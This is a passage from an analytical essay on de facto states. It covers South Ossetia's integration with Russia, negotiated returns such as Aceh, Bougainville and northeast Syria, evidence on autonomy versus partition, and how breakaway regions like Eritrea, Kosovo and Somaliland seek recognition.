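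Kambolov won the early presidential election on 18 September with about 85% of the vote, on a turnout of 32,869, according to The Messenger's *Kambolov Declared Winner of Tskhinvali 'Presidential Vote,' West Condemns Process* (2026). The European Union called the result null and void. Vedomosti's *Президент Южной Осетии сократил число органов власти* (2026) reports that he reorganised the government in October, partly to make it easier to work with Russian federal bodies. His new prime minister was born in South Ossetia but had spent more than twenty years in the Russian court system. Apsny.ge's *Российские чиновники занимают ключевые посты в оккупированном Цхинвальском регионе* reports that two of the three deputies had been officials in Russia.

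Russian officials have sent mixed signals about South Ossetia's future. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied in June that the change of leadership was connected to joining Russia. Radio Tavisupleba's *ცხინვალი ანექსიის მოლოდინში?* reports this denial alongside a remark by an unnamed source in Putin's administration, who told the newspaper Kommersant that the time had come to settle South Ossetia's status.

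The main argument against Russia annexing South Ossetia is that it would damage Russia's relations with Georgia. The Russian political strategist David Gazzati, in JAMnews' *'De facto annexation': Russia and South Ossetia sign new alliance agreement*, argues that Russia depends on Georgia for its overland route south and for goods that sanctions keep it from buying directly. He expects that annexation would provoke unrest in Georgia and push it back towards the West. Russia still has a working relationship with Georgia, whereas it had little left to lose in its relations with Ukraine when it annexed Ukrainian territory in September 2022.

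| | Donetsk and Luhansk, August 2022 | South Ossetia, late 2026 | Abkhazia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by Russia | Since February 2022 | Since 2008 | Since 2008 |
| Leader | Local | Former Russian official | Local |
| Army | Under Russian direction | Partly merged with Russia's | Its own, alongside a Russian base |
| Leaders' stated aim | To join Russia | To join Russia | Independence under Russian protection |
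| Russia at war with the parent state | Yes | No | No |

Abkhazia has not moved nearly as far. In November 2024 protesters stormed its parliament to stop an agreement that would have given Russian investors extensive property rights, and the president, Aslan Bzhania, resigned. His successor, Badra Gunba, is closer to Moscow than the protesters were, but he is a local politician and commands a separate army. More than 4,500 troops took part in its exercises in October 2026, according to *Sputnik недели* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Abkhazia. But Russia opened polling stations in both territories for its own parliamentary election in September 2026, and Georgia's security service believes Russia is preparing the ground to annex both.

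South Ossetia may already have stopped being a de facto state under some definitions. Pegg's definition requires leaders who rose to power at least partly by their own strength, which is hard to claim of Kambolov, given his career. South Ossetia still meets Florea's conditions because it has a president, a parliament and recognition from a few governments. If Russia never formally annexes the territory, researchers may disagree about when its separate existence ended, as they do about Anjouan.

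## How a de facto state returns by agreement

Rejoining the parent state is harder than joining a patron, as South Ossetia's leaders want to do, because separatists usually have to disarm before they know whether the government will keep its promises. Even so, six of Florea's 34 de facto states went back without being reconquered. The terms are well documented in four of these cases (Aceh, Eastern Slavonia, Bougainville and Gagauzia), and there have since been two more cases, in the Philippines and Syria. The agreements show what persuaded separatists to take the risk.

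### Aceh

The Free Aceh Movement, known by its Indonesian initials GAM, had fought since 1976 for the independence of Aceh, a gas-rich province at the northern tip of Sumatra. It grew quickly after President Suharto fell in 1998, and in many villages it collected taxes and ran the administration. Two ceasefires failed. The December 2002 ceasefire required GAM to store its weapons and the army to pull back, but each side accused the other of breaking it. In May 2003 Indonesia declared martial law and launched an offensive that drove GAM into the hills.

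On 26 December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami killed roughly 170,000 people in Aceh. Peace talks opened in Helsinki a month later, led by Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland. Before the tsunami, Indonesian officials had already been in contact with GAM for months and Ahtisaari had agreed to host talks, though the tsunami often gets the credit for the peace.

The same tsunami killed about 35,000 people in Sri Lanka, many of them in areas under Tamil Tiger control. The government and the Tigers agreed to distribute aid jointly, but the Supreme Court suspended the arrangement, and war resumed in 2006. The Tigers still had a strong army and a large territory, whereas GAM had lost most of its ground. Indonesia also had a new president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, who wanted a settlement. The tsunami probably sped up a deal that was already possible. It also brought thousands of foreign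 aid workers into Aceh, which the army had kept closed, so both sides had more to lose by returning to war.

GAM dropped its demand for independence in February 2005, and the two sides signed a memorandum on 15 August. Its main terms were:

- GAM would demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons in four stages by the end of the year.
- Indonesia would withdraw the soldiers and police it had brought in from elsewhere, in step with the disarmament. It could keep 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in Aceh.
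- GAM's prisoners would receive an amnesty.
- Aceh would keep 70% of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources.
- The Acehnese could form local political parties, which Indonesian law did not allow elsewhere.
- Monitors from the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and five Southeast Asian countries would verify the exchange and settle disputes.

Disarming and withdrawing in stages limited what either side could lose by trusting the other. If Indonesia had kept its troops in place after the first stage, GAM would have given up only about a quarter of the agreed weapons. Both sides finished on time, and Indonesia withdrew more than 31,000 soldiers and police.

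The peace has probably lasted because GAM gained power that did not depend on weapons. The monitors cannot explain it, since they were unarmed and left in December 2006, by which time the government could have broken its promises with little military risk. That month Irwandi Yusuf, a former GAM strategist who had escaped from prison during the tsunami, won the election for governor. In 2009 GAM's own party won 33 of the 69 seats in the provincial parliament. The former rebels now controlled a large budget, and Jakarta no longer faced an armed independence movement. The 2006 law on Aceh's government gave the province less authority than the memorandum had promised, but GAM's leaders contested this through politics.

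### Eastern Slavonia

When Croatia overran most of Krajina in August 1995, local Serbs still held Eastern Slavonia, a strip of about 2,600 square kilometres on the Serbian border. It returned to Croatia peacefully in January 1998. *The Reintegration of De Facto States* (van Gerwen 2021) compares the two territories because they had the same parent state and the same patron, but only Krajina fell by force. Some scholars do not count Eastern Slavonia separately, since it never declared independence apart from Krajina.

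An attack on Eastern Slavonia was riskier because the Yugoslav army was just across the Danube and might have defended territory on its own border. Milošević was also about to negotiate an end to the Bosnian war and still wanted relief from the UN sanctions. The local Serbs had seen that Belgrade did not defend Knin. On 12 November 1995 they signed the Erdut Agreement, which asked the UN to govern the area for a year, with a possible one-year extension.

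The UN sent about 5,000 soldiers with tanks and helicopters, under an American administrator, Jacques Klein. The mission disarmed the Serb units within a month, by June 1996, and organised local elections in April 1997. Croatia took control only a year and a half after the Serbs gave up their weapons to the UN. This delay protected the Serbs just after disarmament, when the commitment problem was at its worst.

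The Serbs got much less than the Z-4 plan had offered Krajina in early 1995. The Erdut Agreement gave them minority rights and a joint council of Serb-majority municipalities, but no self-governing region. Many left for Serbia before and after the handover, whereas almost the whole Serb population of Krajina had fled within days.

### Bougainville

Bougainville is a group of islands in the east of Papua New Guinea. Anger over the Panguna copper mine, which polluted the land and paid local people little, led to an uprising in the late 1980s. The rebels declared independence in 1990, and the war that followed killed up to 15,000 people. In early 1997 the government hired foreign mercenaries to win the war. The army arrested them, the prime minister stood aside, and the government had no credible military option left. A truce followed in October 1997 and a permanent ceasefire in April 1998.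 Unarmed monitors from Australia, New Zealand and other Pacific countries oversaw both.

The two sides still disagreed about independence, so the peace agreement of August 2001 postponed that decision. It gave Bougainville its own government, elected in 2005, and promised a referendum ten to fifteen years after that election, with independence as one of the choices. Papua New Guinea's government expected autonomy to win people over, while the rebels expected to win the vote.

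Under the agreement, the constitutional amendments that created the autonomous region took effect only after a UN mission had verified that the fighters had locked their weapons in containers. Papua New Guinea's parliament could not later change those provisions without the consent of Bougainville's legislature, but it kept the final decision on the referendum result.

In 2019, 97.7% of Bougainville's voters chose independence. On 2 December 2026, after several postponements, Papua New Guinea's parliament voted 81 to 25 against ratifying the result (Islands Business, *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville independence vote*, 2026). Ratification needed three-quarters of the 118 members, or 89 votes. Bougainville's vice-president, Ezekiel Masatt, says the Speaker imposed that threshold in breach of existing agreements (Boursorama, *Bougainville fustige le refus par la Papouasie-Nouvelle-Guinée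 de lui accorder l'indépendance*, 2026). The threshold did not decide the outcome, because 25 votes was also far short of a simple majority.

Prime Minister James Marape proposed 15 more years of self-government, economic development and consultation before parliament takes up the question again, according to Infobae's *Aunque obtuvo más del 97% en un plebiscito, Papúa Nueva Guinea rechaza* (2026). Masatt replied that there was no appetite for further talks. A delay could satisfy both sides in 2001 because nobody knew how the vote would go, but another offers Bougainvilleans little now that they have voted.

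Before the vote, Bougainville's government planned to declare self-government in September 2027 and reach full independence by 2030, a target that Xinhua's *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville region's bid for independence* (2026) also gives. Its president, Ishmael Toroama, a former rebel commander, has since promised to pursue independence within the existing legal framework and asked people to stay calm, according to PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026). That framework leaves the decision to parliament, so he can succeed within it only if parliament changes its mind. If Bougainville declared independence without consent and governed itself for two years, it could become a de facto state again.

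The 2001 agreement has nevertheless kept the peace for 25 years. Papua New Guinea held the promised referendum but had never agreed to accept the result.

### Gagauzia and Mindanao

The Gagauz are a Turkic-speaking, mostly Orthodox Christian people in southern Moldova. They declared their own republic in 1990, largely because they feared that Moldova would unite with Romania. Moldova lost a war over Transnistria in 1992 and had good reason to avoid another conflict. In December 1994 its parliament passed a law that gave Gagauzia an elected assembly and a governor with a seat in the national government. The law also addressed the Gagauz's main fear by allowing them to determine their own future if Moldova ceases to be an independent state. Moldova gave up nothing through this clause as long as it stayed independent.

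Relations have often been bad since then. In August 2025 a Moldovan court sentenced the governor, Evghenia Guțul, to seven years in prison for illegally financing a political party, charges she denies. Her supporters protested, but the dispute has not led to war.

In Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front fought for decades for a separate Muslim state. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down its agreement with the government, and fighting resumed. The 2014 agreement therefore made disarmament depend on political steps. The Front would decommission 40,000 fighters in four phases, most of them only after Congress had passed a law creating the autonomous region and voters had approved it.

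The vote took place in early 2019, and about 26,000 fighters have since been decommissioned. In July 2025 the Front suspended the decommissioning of the remaining 14,000, complaining that the government had not delivered the support it had promised them. The government disputed this. By the end of 2025 the region had still not held its first parliamentary election, originally due in 2022. The phases have protected the Front, which can still withhold fighters from decommissioning, but they have also left the settlement incomplete more than a decade after the signing.

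### Northeast Syria, 2025–2026

During Syria's civil war, Kurdish forces took control of much of the northeast and set up what became the Autonomous Administration of North and East Syria. Its army, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), formed in 2015 with American support to fight the Islamic State and had around 100,000 fighters at its peak. The Administration wanted self-rule inside Syria and never declared independence. It arguably meets Florea's requirement of "some degree of separation", but stricter definitions of a de facto state exclude it.

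Islamist-led rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 10 March 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to merge the northeast's civil and military institutions into the Syrian state by the end of the year. According to *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni 2026), a timeline published by Syria's state news agency, the state would also take over the region's border crossings, airport and oil and gas fields. In return, the agreement guaranteed the rights of the Kurds as part of the Syrian nation.

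The two sides could not agree on how the SDF would join the army, who would command it, or how much autonomy the region would keep. After the deadline passed, government forces took a large part of the SDF's territory in January 2026. Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026) reports that a ceasefire on 18 January required the SDF to withdraw east of the Euphrates and hand over the provinces of Raqqa and Deir al-Zour.

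| | Agreement of March 2025 | Ceasefire of 18 January 2026 | Agreement of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDF fighters | Would join the state's forces, in a form left open | Would join the ministries individually | Would form their own brigades in the army |
| Raqqa and Deir al-Zour | Under SDF control | Transferred to the government | Under government control |
| Hasakah and Qamishli | Under SDF control | Under SDF control | Government security forces would enter both cities |
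| Civil administration | Would merge into the state | Would come under the state | Would merge into the state, with staff keeping their jobs |

The SDF got better terms for its fighters on 29 January than it had eleven days earlier, probably partly because Damascus wanted to avoid a battle in the Kurdish cities. In the talks between the two agreements, Damascus offered to keep the army out of the centres of Hasakah and Qamishli if the SDF accepted a detailed plan, according to Minval Politika's *Дамаск и SDF договорились о поэтапной интеграции Хасаки*. Abdi could also nominate a deputy defence minister and the governor of Hasakah. Fighters who stay together in their own brigades are easier to mobilise again than fighters scattered through the army, which gives the Kurds some protection if the government breaks its word.

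Both sides have carried out much of the agreement. By late July four brigades had joined the army, the two sides had released more than 1,000 detainees, and the state had taken over prisons, oil wells and border crossings, according to Shafaq News' *Syria-SDF integration enters 'final phase'*. Its source was a member of the presidential team that oversaw the process, so he had an interest in reporting progress. Abdi declared the integration of the SDF and the Autonomous Administration complete on 20 August, and announced in Damascus on 25 August that both had dissolved. But on 5 September a Syrian official still described the integration only as "moving toward completion", in the headline of Arab News' *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat* (2026).

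The Kurds' political gains are less secure. Al-Sharaa issued a decree in January on their citizenship and cultural rights, but in late August those rights were still not in the constitution (Aldroubi, 2026, *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*). A president can withdraw a decree much more easily than parliament can change a constitution. On the day he dissolved his army, Abdi was still asking for a clear position on schooling in Kurdish. No foreign mission monitored the exchange either. The United States, the SDF's main backer, supported the merger and removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism the day before the announcement.

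### Agreements signed under threat of force

The American envoy, Tom Barrack, said the Syrian settlement had produced "not winners and losers", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SDF formally dissolves after integration into Syrian state*. That is hard to accept after the SDF's defeats in January, but the settlement can still count as an agreement, since few agreements are reached without a threat of force.

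| Case | Military position when the sides signed | What the separatists obtained | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gagauzia, 1994 | Little fighting; Moldova weak after Transnistria | Autonomy and a right to leave if Moldova lost its independence | None by troops or monitors |
| Eastern Slavonia, 1995 | Croatia had just overrun Krajina | Minority rights | 5,000 UN soldiers |
| Bougainville, 2001 | Stalemate | Autonomy and a referendum | Unarmed monitors and a UN mission |
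| Aceh, 2005 | GAM driven into the hills | Self-government, local parties, resource revenue | Unarmed monitors |
| Mindanao, 2014 | Stalemate | An autonomous region | Foreign monitors and an independent disarmament body |
| Northeast Syria, 2026 | SDF had lost much of its territory | Their own brigades, posts and a decree on rights | None |

The bargaining example shows why a threat can make agreement easier. With a 60% chance of victory, the government expected 45 points from war and the separatists 25, so the separatists could hope for a deal worth between 25 and 55. If the government's chance rises to 90%, war is worth 75 to it and −5 to them. The separatists can now hope for at most 25 points, but they also have less to fear from a broken promise, because ending up with 0 is better than war. Separatists close to defeat can therefore sign an agreement that would have been foolish to sign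 when they were strong.

One workable way to judge whether a de facto state returned by agreement is to ask who controlled the territory when the two sides signed, and whether the separatists could still refuse. Eastern Slavonia did return by agreement, because its Serbs held the whole area and Croatia would have had to fight for it. Aceh is less clear. GAM had lost most of its ground, but it could have continued a guerrilla war, and it received substantial terms. Nagorno-Karabakh did not return by agreement, because its president signed the dissolution decree after its army had surrendered.

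Northeast Syria falls between these cases. The government took much of the territory by force and the rest by agreement. Under Van Gerwen's definition, a peaceful return also considers people's circumstances afterwards, and the January agreement did so with provisions on jobs, displaced people and education. But Florea's usual sign of a peaceful return is autonomy, and the Kurdish-led administration no longer exists. Northeast Syria is best recorded as a mixed case, although in a data set with only two categories it would have to go under either forcible or peaceful return.

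### Whether autonomy only postpones the conflict

An agreement can end a de facto state without ending the dispute that created it. Bougainville's parliamentary defeat raises this possibility. In southern Sudan, the autonomy agreed in 1972 collapsed into war eleven years later. *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (Chapman and Roeder, 2007) makes the best-known statistical argument against autonomy.

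One study examined 72 civil wars that ended between 1945 and 2002 and in which one side wanted its own state. It classified the outcomes by what happened afterwards, regardless of any treaty terms, and checked whether violence between the same parties resumed within two years. The four outcomes were partition, which created separate sovereign states; de facto separation, which left the separatists in control without a settlement; autonomy, which gave the region its own government under the central state; and unitary rule, which put both sides under a single government.

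| Arrangement after the war | Cases | Violence resumed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 7 | 14% |
| De facto separation | 10 | 50% |
| Unitary rule | 46 | 63% |
| Autonomy | 9 | 67% |

One explanation for why autonomy can lead to conflict is that it keeps the two sides in constant dispute over who decides what, from taxes to schools, and lets each put pressure on the other without starting a war. A regional government can withhold revenue or organise protests, and the central government can retaliate in similar ways, so conflicts can escalate in small steps. Autonomy also gives regional leaders the means to strengthen a separate national identity. After partition, the two sides share fewer decisions, and putting pressure on each other requires something as drastic as a blockade or an invasion.

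The figures do not show that autonomy is worse than unitary rule. One fewer failure among the nine autonomy cases would lower the failure rate to 56%, below that of unitary rule. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. In Chapman and Roeder's regression, which controls for the war's length and deaths, national income, the size of the army and the presence of peacekeepers, there is no significant difference in peace between autonomy and unitary rule. Only partition differs significantly, and that result depends on seven cases.

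The paper's autonomy cases also differ from the returns by agreement described above. Its list has ten entries, one more than its percentages imply, and does not include Aceh, Bougainville, Gagauzia, Mindanao or Eastern Slavonia. Three entries cover the same conflict in Burma, in 1951, 1982 and 1995. Two more are Tibet in 1951 and Chechnya in 2001, where the central government imposed the arrangement by military force. The high failure rate is therefore weak evidence about autonomy that separatists negotiated while they could still fight.

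Florea's six agreements do not give a fair success rate either. None led to renewed war within two years, but his data would probably not count a de facto state as ended if its agreement collapsed at once or if voters rejected it, as happened with the UN plan for Cyprus in 2004.

The two-year limit also excludes later failures, such as Sudan's return to war in 1983 and the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000, which followed a partition and killed tens of thousands. Chapman and Roeder tested longer periods with other data and found that countries that had split from the same state were not significantly more likely than other pairs to have armed disputes. In the narrowest version of that test, however, the estimated risk for these countries was higher, and the difference was close to statistically significant.

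Chapman and Roeder's main opponent is the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis, whose 2000 study found little evidence that partition prevents renewed war. They began with his data but objected that he had grouped sovereign partition with ceasefire lines and some forms of autonomy. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl again concluded that partition does not generally reduce the risk of renewed war. Selection is also a problem, and control variables may not solve it. Governments rarely accept partition unless they have lost the war or outside powers insist, and either condition could keep the peace by itself.

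*Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, finds that autonomy lowers the risk of war where a group has not yet fought the state, but that after a war it works better when the group also shares power in the central government. Gagauzia's governor has had such a share since 1995, and the Syrian agreement let Abdi nominate a deputy defence minister. Aceh had no guaranteed place in Jakarta's cabinet, but its peace has lasted more than twenty years.

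## How a de facto state becomes a recognized one

In Bougainville, 97.7% of voters chose independence, but Papua New Guinea's parliament refused to ratify the result. Eritrea in 1993 and southern Sudan in 2011 voted for independence by similar margins, and both joined the United Nations within about six months. The states they left, Ethiopia and Sudan, had promised in advance to accept the outcome, whereas Papua New Guinea had promised only to hold the vote.

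Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, describe two routes to statehood. A separatist movement can get its parent state's consent, or it can take its independence, establish its own rule and then win recognition from other states. A de facto state is already on the second, harder route and lacks only recognition.

The usual final step is admission to the United Nations. An applicant needs nine of the fifteen votes on the Security Council, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) may vote against it. It then needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. A single permanent member that backs the parent state can therefore keep out an entity that most states accept.

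### Eritrea

Eritrea was an Italian colony on the Red Sea until Britain captured it in 1941. The United Nations joined it to Ethiopia in a federation in 1952, and Emperor Haile Selassie abolished the federation ten years later. By then a war for independence had begun. From the late 1970s the strongest rebel movement was the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF), which ran schools, clinics and workshops in the mountains it held. It proposed a referendum in 1980, but no government took this up, and none recognised Eritrea during the thirty years of war. The United States armed Ethiopia until 1977, and the Soviet Union armed it afterwards.

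Soviet military aid to Ethiopia dwindled at the end of the 1980s. In February 1990 the EPLF captured Massawa, the port through which Ethiopia supplied its army in Eritrea, and on 24 May 1991 it entered the capital, Asmara. Four days later its allies, a coalition of Ethiopian rebels led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front, took Addis Ababa with the help of Eritrean units, and the government that had fought to keep Eritrea collapsed.

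The Eritreans had helped Ethiopia's new rulers win, and the new rulers had no army that could retake Eritrea. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, they could expect to gain almost nothing from war, so they gave up little by consenting. At a conference in July 1991 they accepted Eritrea's right to decide its own future. The EPLF agreed in return to wait two years before the vote, and Ethiopia kept the use of the port of Assab.

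Eritrea held its referendum in April 1993 with UN observers present, and 99.8% of about 1.1 million voters chose independence. Ethiopia recognised the result, and Eritrea joined the United Nations on 28 May. Other governments did not require it to become a democracy, and it has held no national election since independence.

### South Sudan

The Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA) fought the government in Khartoum from 1983. By the early 2000s it held much of the southern countryside, the government held the main towns and the oil fields, and neither could win. Outside pressure then made the government more willing to negotiate. It had sheltered Osama bin Laden in the 1990s, and after the attacks of September 2001 it had reason to fear the United States. American Christian groups had also taken up the southern cause, and in October 2002 Congress passed a law that threatened sanctions if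 the government did not negotiate in good faith.

Kenya hosted the talks for a regional organisation of East African states, with American, British and Norwegian support. The government accepted the principle of a referendum in July 2002, and the two sides signed a full peace agreement in January 2005. The agreement gave the south its own government and half the revenue from southern oil for six years, to be followed by a vote on independence.

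The agreement also let the SPLA remain a separate army, while Khartoum withdrew most of its troops from the south. After the Addis Ababa agreement of 1972, southern fighters had instead joined the national army, and the government was able to dismantle the region's autonomy eleven years later. To cancel the vote in 2011, Khartoum would have had to fight an army that six years of oil money had strengthened.

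In January 2011, 98.8% of voters in southern Sudan chose independence. Sudan recognised the new state on 8 July, the day before it formally became independent, and the United Nations admitted it on 14 July. The United States had offered to take Sudan off its list of state sponsors of terrorism if it respected the vote. Sudan also had a financial reason to cooperate, because the pipeline that carried the south's oil to the sea ran through its territory. That year, the Harvard Political Review quoted a scholar who thought secession had succeeded only on the understanding that oil revenue would keep flowing north.

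South Sudan had very weak institutions when it became a state. Only about a quarter of its adults could read, and oil supplied nearly all of the government's revenue. In January 2012 it shut down its own oil production in a dispute with Sudan over transit fees. Civil war broke out in December 2013 between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir and supporters of Riek Machar, the vice-president he had dismissed. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that the war had caused about 380,000 deaths by April 2018, roughly half of them from violence, but no government withdrew its recognition of South Sudan.

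### East Timor and Kosovo

East Timor's separatists had almost no territory left when their parent state, Indonesia, allowed the territory to become independent. Indonesia invaded the former Portuguese colony in December 1975, days after it declared independence, and annexed it the next year. Most governments never accepted the annexation. In January 1999 Indonesia's new president, B. J. Habibie, unexpectedly offered the Timorese a choice between autonomy and independence. Indonesia depended on international loans after the Asian financial crisis, and the occupation had become expensive and embarrassing.

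The United Nations organised East Timor's vote on 30 August 1999, and 78.5% chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed much of the territory's infrastructure. Under pressure from the United States and international lenders, President Habibie admitted an Australian-led force in September, and Indonesia's highest assembly revoked the annexation in October. The United Nations governed East Timor until its independence in May 2002. Outsiders built most of the government after Indonesia had consented.

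Kosovo never obtained its parent state's consent. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, until Serbian forces left the province, and the United Nations then administered it. Martti Ahtisaari, who had mediated in Aceh, recommended independence under international supervision in 2007, but Russia blocked his plan in the Security Council. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008, and the United States, Britain and France recognised it the next day.

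More than a hundred states have since recognised Kosovo, though the number is disputed because Serbia has persuaded some to withdraw recognition. Kosovo belongs to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank but not to the United Nations, where Russia and China can block its membership. Five members of the European Union also withhold recognition, including Spain and Cyprus, which face separatists of their own.

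### The argument that great powers decide

Kosovo's partial recognition fits the political scientist Bridget Coggins's argument that strong states admit new members based on their own interests more than on what separatists achieve at home. *Friends in High Places* (Coggins 2011) tests this on secessionist movements between 1931 and 2000 and the great powers' responses to them. According to Fazal and Griffiths, who use the same definition, a movement can enter her data set without controlling any territory, as long as it lasts a week, has at least 100 people and a flag, claims at least 100 square kilometres and declares independence.

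Coggins used a Cox model, a form of survival analysis, to estimate how much each factor multiplies the hazard, here the chance that a great power that has not yet recognised a movement will do so. A conference poster by Huddleston (2018), *Continuous Recognition*, reproduces the main results from Coggins's 2014 book.

| Factor | Multiplies the chance of recognition by |
|---|---|
| Another great power has already recognised the movement | 28.2 |
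| The region is a unit of an ethnic federation, as the Soviet republics were | 5.4 |
| The separatists have won their war | 5.3 |
| The conflict has killed 1,000 people or more | 0.7 |
| The great power and the parent state are both autocracies | 0.2 |

Suppose a great power has a 1% chance of recognising a movement in a given year. If the separatists win their war, the chance rises to about 5%. If another great power recognises them, it rises to about 25%. Military victory therefore raises the chance of recognition, but by much less than another great power's recognition does.

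*How Do States Respond to Secession?* (Coggins 2017) explains why strong states act together on recognition. A government that recognises a breakaway region alone may offend the parent state, encourage separatists at home and lose the goodwill of its peers, so it often keeps to the status quo. Governments are more willing to recognise a new state that would weaken an enemy or strengthen a friend. Events inside the territory decide the outcome only when the strong states disagree; otherwise their shared position does.

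The figure of 28 probably overstates how far great powers copy each other, because they would also recognise a movement at about the same time if they were all responding to the same event. When the leaders of the Soviet republics dissolved the union in December 1991, the great powers recognised most of the republics within weeks, and would have done so even without watching each other. Huddleston's table does not include the parent state's consent as a factor, though it is the most likely common cause.

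In Coggins's data, about two-thirds of the movements that demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually got it. Only four of Florea's 34 de facto states did, or three if Kosovo does not count. Many of Coggins's successes were colonies or members of dissolving federations, whose rulers let them go before they could spend two years as unrecognised states. De facto states are largely the cases in which the parent state refused to let them go.

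Huddleston objects that formal recognition is a poor measure of support because it comes at the end of a long process. He combined data on aid, arms transfers, sanctions, UN votes and interventions into a score for each outside power's stance towards each movement. The American score for Kosovo rose after the conflict escalated in the late 1990s, about a decade before the United States recognised it. Earlier recognition by another great power has no statistically detectable effect on the score, whereas war victories and heavy violence raise it. Coggins's result may therefore hold for formal recognition, which governments coordinate, but not for the support that precedes it.

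### Whether good government earns recognition

A rival view is that a territory can earn recognition by governing well. The United Nations made this its policy in Kosovo, under the slogan "standards before status". From 2003 Kosovo's institutions had to meet targets in areas such as the rule of law and minority rights before talks on the territory's future could begin. In March 2004 Albanian mobs attacked Serbs and burned churches, and 19 people died. A UN envoy reported in 2005 that Kosovo had met the standards only unevenly, but he recommended starting the talks anyway because he thought delay would make things worse.

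The other successes do not support this view either. South Sudan joined the United Nations with hardly any functioning administration, and East Timor was still under UN government when its independence became certain. The EPLF governed well by wartime standards, but it did so for more than a decade without any state recognizing it. Coggins notes that outside states did not usually require full control of the territory, let alone good administration. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the United Nations in May 1992, when Serb forces held more than half of its territory.

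Violence may even help more than good conduct. The Global Observatory, a site on international affairs, observes that most secessionists are peaceful but that the violent ones tend to win recognition as states. This comparison is not a fair test of violence, however, because the two groups differ in more than their tactics. *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, a study of movements since 1900, finds that many have a legal route to independence, which shapes the methods they choose. Separatists with such a route have little reason to fight.

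Governing well requires control of territory, but the evidence on whether such control brings recognition or outside support is mixed. Huddleston's 2018 analysis finds that seizing and holding territory does not move other states towards recognition. *Foulweather Friends* (Huddleston 2021) finds that outside support does rise when separatists gain control of territory, and also when violence is heavy or a major power recognises them. Huddleston argues that outsiders prefer stability and so back separatists once a new status quo seems close. Even if the later finding is right, separatists attract support because their territory seems likely to stay separate, which could also be true under a brutal government.

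### How much the parent state's consent matters

Eritrea, South Sudan and East Timor all obtained their parent state's consent before they were generally recognised. When Singapore separated from Malaysia in 1965, Malaysia was the first to recognise it and other states followed, as Green notes in *Successful Secession and the Value of International Recognition*. Cases where the parent state and the great powers disagreed about recognition are more useful for separating the effect of consent from that of great-power support. Some of these cases fall outside Florea's list because they were colonies or were resolved too quickly.

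| Case | Parent state consented | The five permanent members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea, 1993 | Yes | None objected | UN member |
| South Sudan, 2011 | Yes | None objected | UN member |
| East Timor, 2002 | Yes | None objected | UN member |
| Transkei, 1976 | Yes | None recognised it | Recognised by no other UN member |
| Bangladesh, 1972 | No | China vetoed its membership | Widely recognised, no UN seat |
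| Bangladesh, 1974 | Yes | None objected | UN member |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1992 | No | None objected | UN member |
| Kosovo, since 2008 | No | Three for, two against | Widely recognised, no UN seat |

A parent state's consent is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for recognition. South Africa was willing to part with Transkei, one of the apartheid-era Bantustans, but other states refused to recognise it because they saw the arrangement as a way to strip black South Africans of their citizenship. Bosnia joined the United Nations before Belgrade recognised it, because the permanent members of the Security Council agreed that the old Yugoslavia was breaking up.

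These cases support Coggins, although part of the pattern follows from the UN's own rules, which give each permanent member a veto. They also show that the parent state's consent can clear the way to UN membership. Four of the five permanent members recognised Bangladesh in 1972, but China vetoed its application in support of Pakistan. Once Pakistan recognised Bangladesh in February 1974, China had no reason to keep objecting, and Bangladesh joined that September. Guinea-Bissau joined on the same day. More than eighty states had already recognised it, according to Green, but it was admitted only after Portugal accepted its independence.

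Great powers can also push a parent state to consent. Sudan and Indonesia agreed to votes partly because the United States and international lenders were pressing them, so South Sudan and East Timor also support Coggins's argument. Eritrea's independence owed more to military victory. American officials backed a referendum when they mediated between the Ethiopian parties in May 1991, but by then the EPLF was about to control the whole territory. The last obstacle is usually the parent state's refusal to consent, which outside pressure or defeat in war can overcome.

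Mikulas Fabry's *Recognizing States*, a history of state recognition since the late eighteenth century, contrasts Eritrea and East Timor, which won general recognition, with Kosovo and Somaliland, which did not. According to Fazal and Griffiths, Fabry argues that legal statehood has become separate from actual control, and that recognition now depends on whether a group has an accepted right to independence. Somaliland is the clearest case of a government that has control but not general recognition.

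### Somaliland

Somaliland declared independence on 18 May 1991, six days before the EPLF entered Asmara. Somaliland and Eritrea had both been separate colonies, and both claimed their colonial borders, which matters because African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had inherited. Fazal and Griffiths observe that this argument helped Eritrea but has not helped Somaliland. Ethiopia's new government consented to Eritrea's independence, but Somalia's government had collapsed in January 1991, and for years nobody in Mogadishu could speak for the country. The federal government that other states have recognised since 2012 refuses to consent to Somaliland's independence.

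Somaliland's legal case for recognition rests on its five days of independence in 1960. Britain granted it independence on 26 June, and it united with the former Italian colony to the south on 1 July. Somaliland's foreign ministry argues that the two sides never ratified the same act of union, according to the news aggregator allAfrica. On this view, Somaliland restored its statehood in 1991 rather than seceding. Somalia and the African Union treat the 1960 union as binding.

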